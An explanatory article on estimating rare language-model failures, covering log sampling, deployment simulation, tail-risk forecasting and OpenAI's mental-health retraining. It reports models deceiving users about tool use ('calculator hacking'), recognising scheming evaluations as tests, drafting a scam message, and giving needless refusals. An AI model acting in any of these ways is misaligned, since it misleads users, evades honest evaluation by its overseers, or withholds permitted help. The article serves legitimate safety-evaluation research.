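Three hundred tests without a failure put the failure rate below 1%. If the request appears in 1 in 10,000 conversations, the developer needs about 3 million random conversations to get 300 examples. Even then, the bound applies only to requests like those in the sample.

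Testing only one answer per request can also mislead, because a model gives different answers to the same prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with some randomness, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo 3 7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

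An AI model judged the answers, and with so many tries its mistakes add up. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, 63% of requests would look harmful. Olmo's figure was much lower under the same judge, which suggests that such mistakes don't explain most of Llama's figure.

### Finding rare requests or writing them

A developer can search the logs with a classifier instead of reading conversations at random. Suppose 300 of 3 million conversations are relevant, and the classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would find 270 relevant conversations and flag about 30,000 others by mistake, so a person or another model would have to sort the flagged conversations.

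The 30 requests the classifier misses can bias the result. If the model fails on 5% of the requests the classifier finds but 50% of those it misses, the developer will measure 5% when the true rate is 9.5%. Such a gap is realistic because requests that hide their purpose are probably hard for both the classifier and the model.

A search for faults can start from users' reactions. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had AI judges look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse. These were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. Because the judges didn't need a list of faults, they could find ones that nobody had thought to test for.

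But this method is better at detecting harm to the user than harm to other people. In one conversation, ChatGPT rewrote a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge flagged it only because the user's messages sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". If a calm fraudster had got a usable message for the grandmother, the judge would have had no such sign to detect.

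Developers can also test each category of request separately, then weight each failure rate by the category's share of traffic to get the overall average. This needs far fewer tests than random sampling, but the prompts in each category must resemble what people send. Developers often choose prompts that an earlier model failed. Some of those failures happened by chance, so a new model will tend to score better on them even if it is no safer.

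People or models can also write the test cases, which is the only way to cover requests that no customer has made. The results depend on what the writers imagine, and the model may notice that it is in a test. In June 2026, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell test transcripts from real conversations (*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). It classed at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Some of the tests were mathematics and coding exams, which are easy to spot. But in 26.8% of cases in tests for scheming, the model being tested mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated, compared with 0.018% in real use.

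### Replaying customers' conversations

OpenAI's researchers described a way round this problem in a 2025 blog post, and Williams and colleagues tested it on releases in the GPT-5 series. They call it deployment simulation:

1. Draw random conversations from the current model's traffic and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next answer.
3. Have another model grade that answer for each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tools.
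4. After the release, grade real traffic in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

The simulation was compared with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. In the 13 cases where the rate of a type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12. The Challenging Prompts did so in 7, about what chance would give.

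The simulation did less well against the simple forecast that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, it came closer in 11 of 20 categories and was no better on average. It also underestimated "calculator hacking", in which the model used its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues blame this mostly on technical differences between the simulation and the live product, which they say they have since addressed.

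For rare requests, the larger limitation is the sample. The researchers used chats from users who allow OpenAI to use their data, and left out temporary chats, conversations with attachments, and all Enterprise, API and Codex traffic. Companies apply many of the same exclusions when choosing training prompts, so an evaluation built this way can share the training set's gaps. Williams and colleagues also warn that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. A simulation of that size has about a 10% chance of including the failure at all.

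Outside researchers don't have these logs, but they can replay public ones. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used about 100,000 WildChat conversations, enough for a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 0.003% of conversations. On average, the estimates were within roughly a factor of three of the rates in ChatGPT's real traffic. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most connected with agents, such as lying about tools. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024 and consists mostly of short chats.

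### Forecasting failures that have not yet appeared

A test can give some warning of a failure without producing one. In Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Anthropic's researchers measure how close each test prompt comes to drawing out a harmful answer. They call the probability of such an answer the prompt's elicitation probability, p, and convert it to a score:

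$$\psi = -\log(-\log p)$$

Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed a given score tends to form a straight line when plotted against that score. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer prompts.

In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides −log p for the worst prompt by about the same factor, where p is the prompt's chance of producing a harmful answer. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance and the worst in 1,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance, so that −log p has halved. If it halves again with each further tenfold increase, the worst prompt in 10,000 has a chance of about 3%, and the worst in 100,000 about 18%. The developer could make this forecast from 1,000 prompts even if none of them had produced a harmful answer.

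The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Most of these experiments measured the probability of one harmful sentence or keyword, which takes less compute than judging whole answers but only approximates the real risk.

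Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and later requests come from the same distribution. They did not test attackers who adapt to the model or users who bring it new kinds of work. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows why this matters. If one prompt in a hundred million is dangerous, a test of a million will probably contain none, while ten billion real requests will contain about a hundred. A line fitted to the other prompts gives no information about the dangerous ones unless the model treats both similarly.

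They also tried the forecast on WildChat prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that an answer would start with an offensive word. The forecast underestimated the highest risk for all eleven models. In one illustration, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60. To correct this, they trained the model so that its worst results followed the forecast's line more closely. This reduced the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, a game about keeping a password secret and a grid with rare traps. They restricted the training so that it could not improve the forecast by making the model riskier.

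Other methods estimate how often a model gives a rare answer to a known request. Angell and colleagues alter the model's internal state to make it less safe, collect its answers, and correct for the alteration:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\,h(y_i)$$

Here k is the number of answers, and h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. π(y | x) is the probability that the original model gives answer y to prompt x, and q(y | x) is the altered model's probability. If the altered model is a thousand times more likely than the original to give a harmful answer, that answer counts for a thousandth. With 500 answers, the researchers could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models.

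They also found that ordinary rewording could greatly change the risk. Microsoft's Phi-4 model had about a one-in-a-million chance of answering a question on the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. For the worst of 25 rewordings, the chance was 19%, so an accurate estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk for another.

Reichherzer and colleagues compare a model before and after safety training, then reverse the change and keep going until failures are frequent enough to count. They measure how quickly the failure rate is changing there and extrapolate back to estimate the trained model's failure rate. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method estimated rates of about 1 in 100,000 from around 1,000 graded answers, while direct testing can take hundreds of thousands.

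Such methods can miss failures that the less safe model doesn't share. In an example from a reader's comment on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, a post about a related method, the original model sometimes calls the user a "buffoon", but the less safe one tends to use "numbskull". Mixing the two makes only "numbskull" more common, so the extrapolation will underestimate how often the original model insults people.

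### ChatGPT and users in distress

OpenAI's work on mental health is an unusually detailed public example of a company measuring and retraining behaviour on rare conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates for October 2025:

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
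| Suicidal thoughts, planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. The newsletter Platformer calculated that, with more than 800 million weekly users, the percentages came to about 560,000 people for psychosis or mania and 1.2 million for each of the other groups. Some people are in more than one group. OpenAI says the estimates may change materially because such conversations are hard to detect, and a system that finds most of them will also flag some by mistake.

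Messages with signs of psychosis or mania occur at the 1-in-10,000 rate used in the earlier calculation. Even if ChatGPT had answered every one of them badly, reducing those bad answers by 65% would have lowered its overall failure rate by less than 0.01 percentage points.

The company therefore wrote detailed guides to good and bad answers for each subject, with advice from more than 170 clinicians, some of whom also wrote model answers. It used the guides to train an update to GPT-5 and to score the results. It scored them in three ways:

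| Subject | Fall in bad answers, real traffic | Fall in bad answers, judged by clinicians | Good answers, automated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 39% | 27% → 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77% → 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% | 50% → 97% |

All the measures improved, which is good evidence that targeted training can change behaviour on rare conversations. The size of the improvement is less certain. The clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the other columns use the August version of GPT-5 as the baseline. The clinicians agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of answers. The automated test scored answers by the same guides that the company used in training, so a high score partly shows that the model learned the guides. The change in real traffic may partly come from other safeguards, such as sending sensitive conversations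 to safer models.

OpenAI also chose the test conversations because they were likely to produce bad answers, and warns that the error rates do not represent normal use.

OpenAI's earlier post *Helping people when they need it most* listed long conversations among the cases where safeguards needed strengthening. In October the company reported over 95% reliability on a new set of difficult long conversations. The work continued in May 2026, when its post *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* described requests that look harmless on their own but not in light of what the user said earlier, sometimes in a different chat.

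After further training, safe answers in long conversations of this kind improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm, and by 16% for harm to others. For risks spread across several chats, the company also gave the model short notes on earlier warning signs. Safe answers by GPT-5.5 Instant then improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm, and by 52% for harm to others. The post does not give the underlying rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

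Long conversations are also harder to test by replaying logs. The old model wrote the earlier answers, so the new model takes over a conversation it might have steered differently. If the new model would have encouraged a delusion from the start, testing only one answer could miss much of the harm. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful benefit from simulating several turns, but their experiments were preliminary and looked at misbehaviour in general.

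### Frequency or severity

How much such rare cases should count is a matter of dispute. The average harm per request can be written as

$$H = \sum_k q_k\, f_k\, c_k$$

where q_k is the share of requests of kind k, f_k is the model's failure rate on them, and c_k is the harm from one failure. Weighting by actual use treats every failure as equally harmful. In the opening example, ordinary failures are then about 17 times as common as rare ones, so the developer should work mainly on ordinary requests. If a rare failure does more than 17 times as much harm, the rare requests account for most of the total. At 1,000 times, they account for 98% of it, and cutting their failure rate from 60% to 10% removes 82% of all the harm.

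The best argument for weighting by use is that developers can measure it. Nobody can observe c_k, and a developer who guesses its value can justify almost any priority. Forecasts based on traffic can be wrong, but the developer can check them after release. Most people make ordinary requests, and small faults such as a wrong dosage or a needless refusal add up across a billion users. Training on customers' requests also avoids the mismatch that made models trained on public language tasks less useful to customers than InstructGPT. A developer who concentrates on imagined disasters may make the model worse for nearly everyone and still fail to anticipate the disasters that occur.

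Supporters of severity weighting can reply that equal weights are also a guess, and a less plausible one. A clumsy summary of the supplier's email wastes a minute of the user's time, while a persuasive message to the grandmother could lead her to lose her savings. The traffic doesn't reflect her interests, because she is not a customer. For the worst risks, Jones and colleagues note, "even a single failure can be catastrophic", and no number of good summaries makes up for it.

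Adversaries further weaken the case for weighting requests by frequency, because they choose what to send and can keep trying until something works. A developer guarding against fraudsters has to care about the wording the model handles worst, however rarely other customers use it.

A developer can report test results without settling the dispute by publishing the failure rate and number of tests for each kind of request and letting readers apply their own weights. Williams and colleagues, who make the strongest case for testing on traffic, still call traditional evaluations crucial for rare, severe risks.

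In training, the weights matter because improving one kind of answer can make another worse. Sometimes this effect is small. OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between ordinary answers written with and without the safety notes. But in Jagadeesh and colleagues' experiment with beneficial traits, refusals in everyday conversations rose by 1.2 percentage points. Suppose all of those extra refusals were needless, and the same training cut failures on the rare requests from 60% to 10%. The training would reduce total harm only if a rare failure were at least 24 times as harmful as a needless refusal. That is probably true of a stolen bank password but not of a mildly offensive joke.
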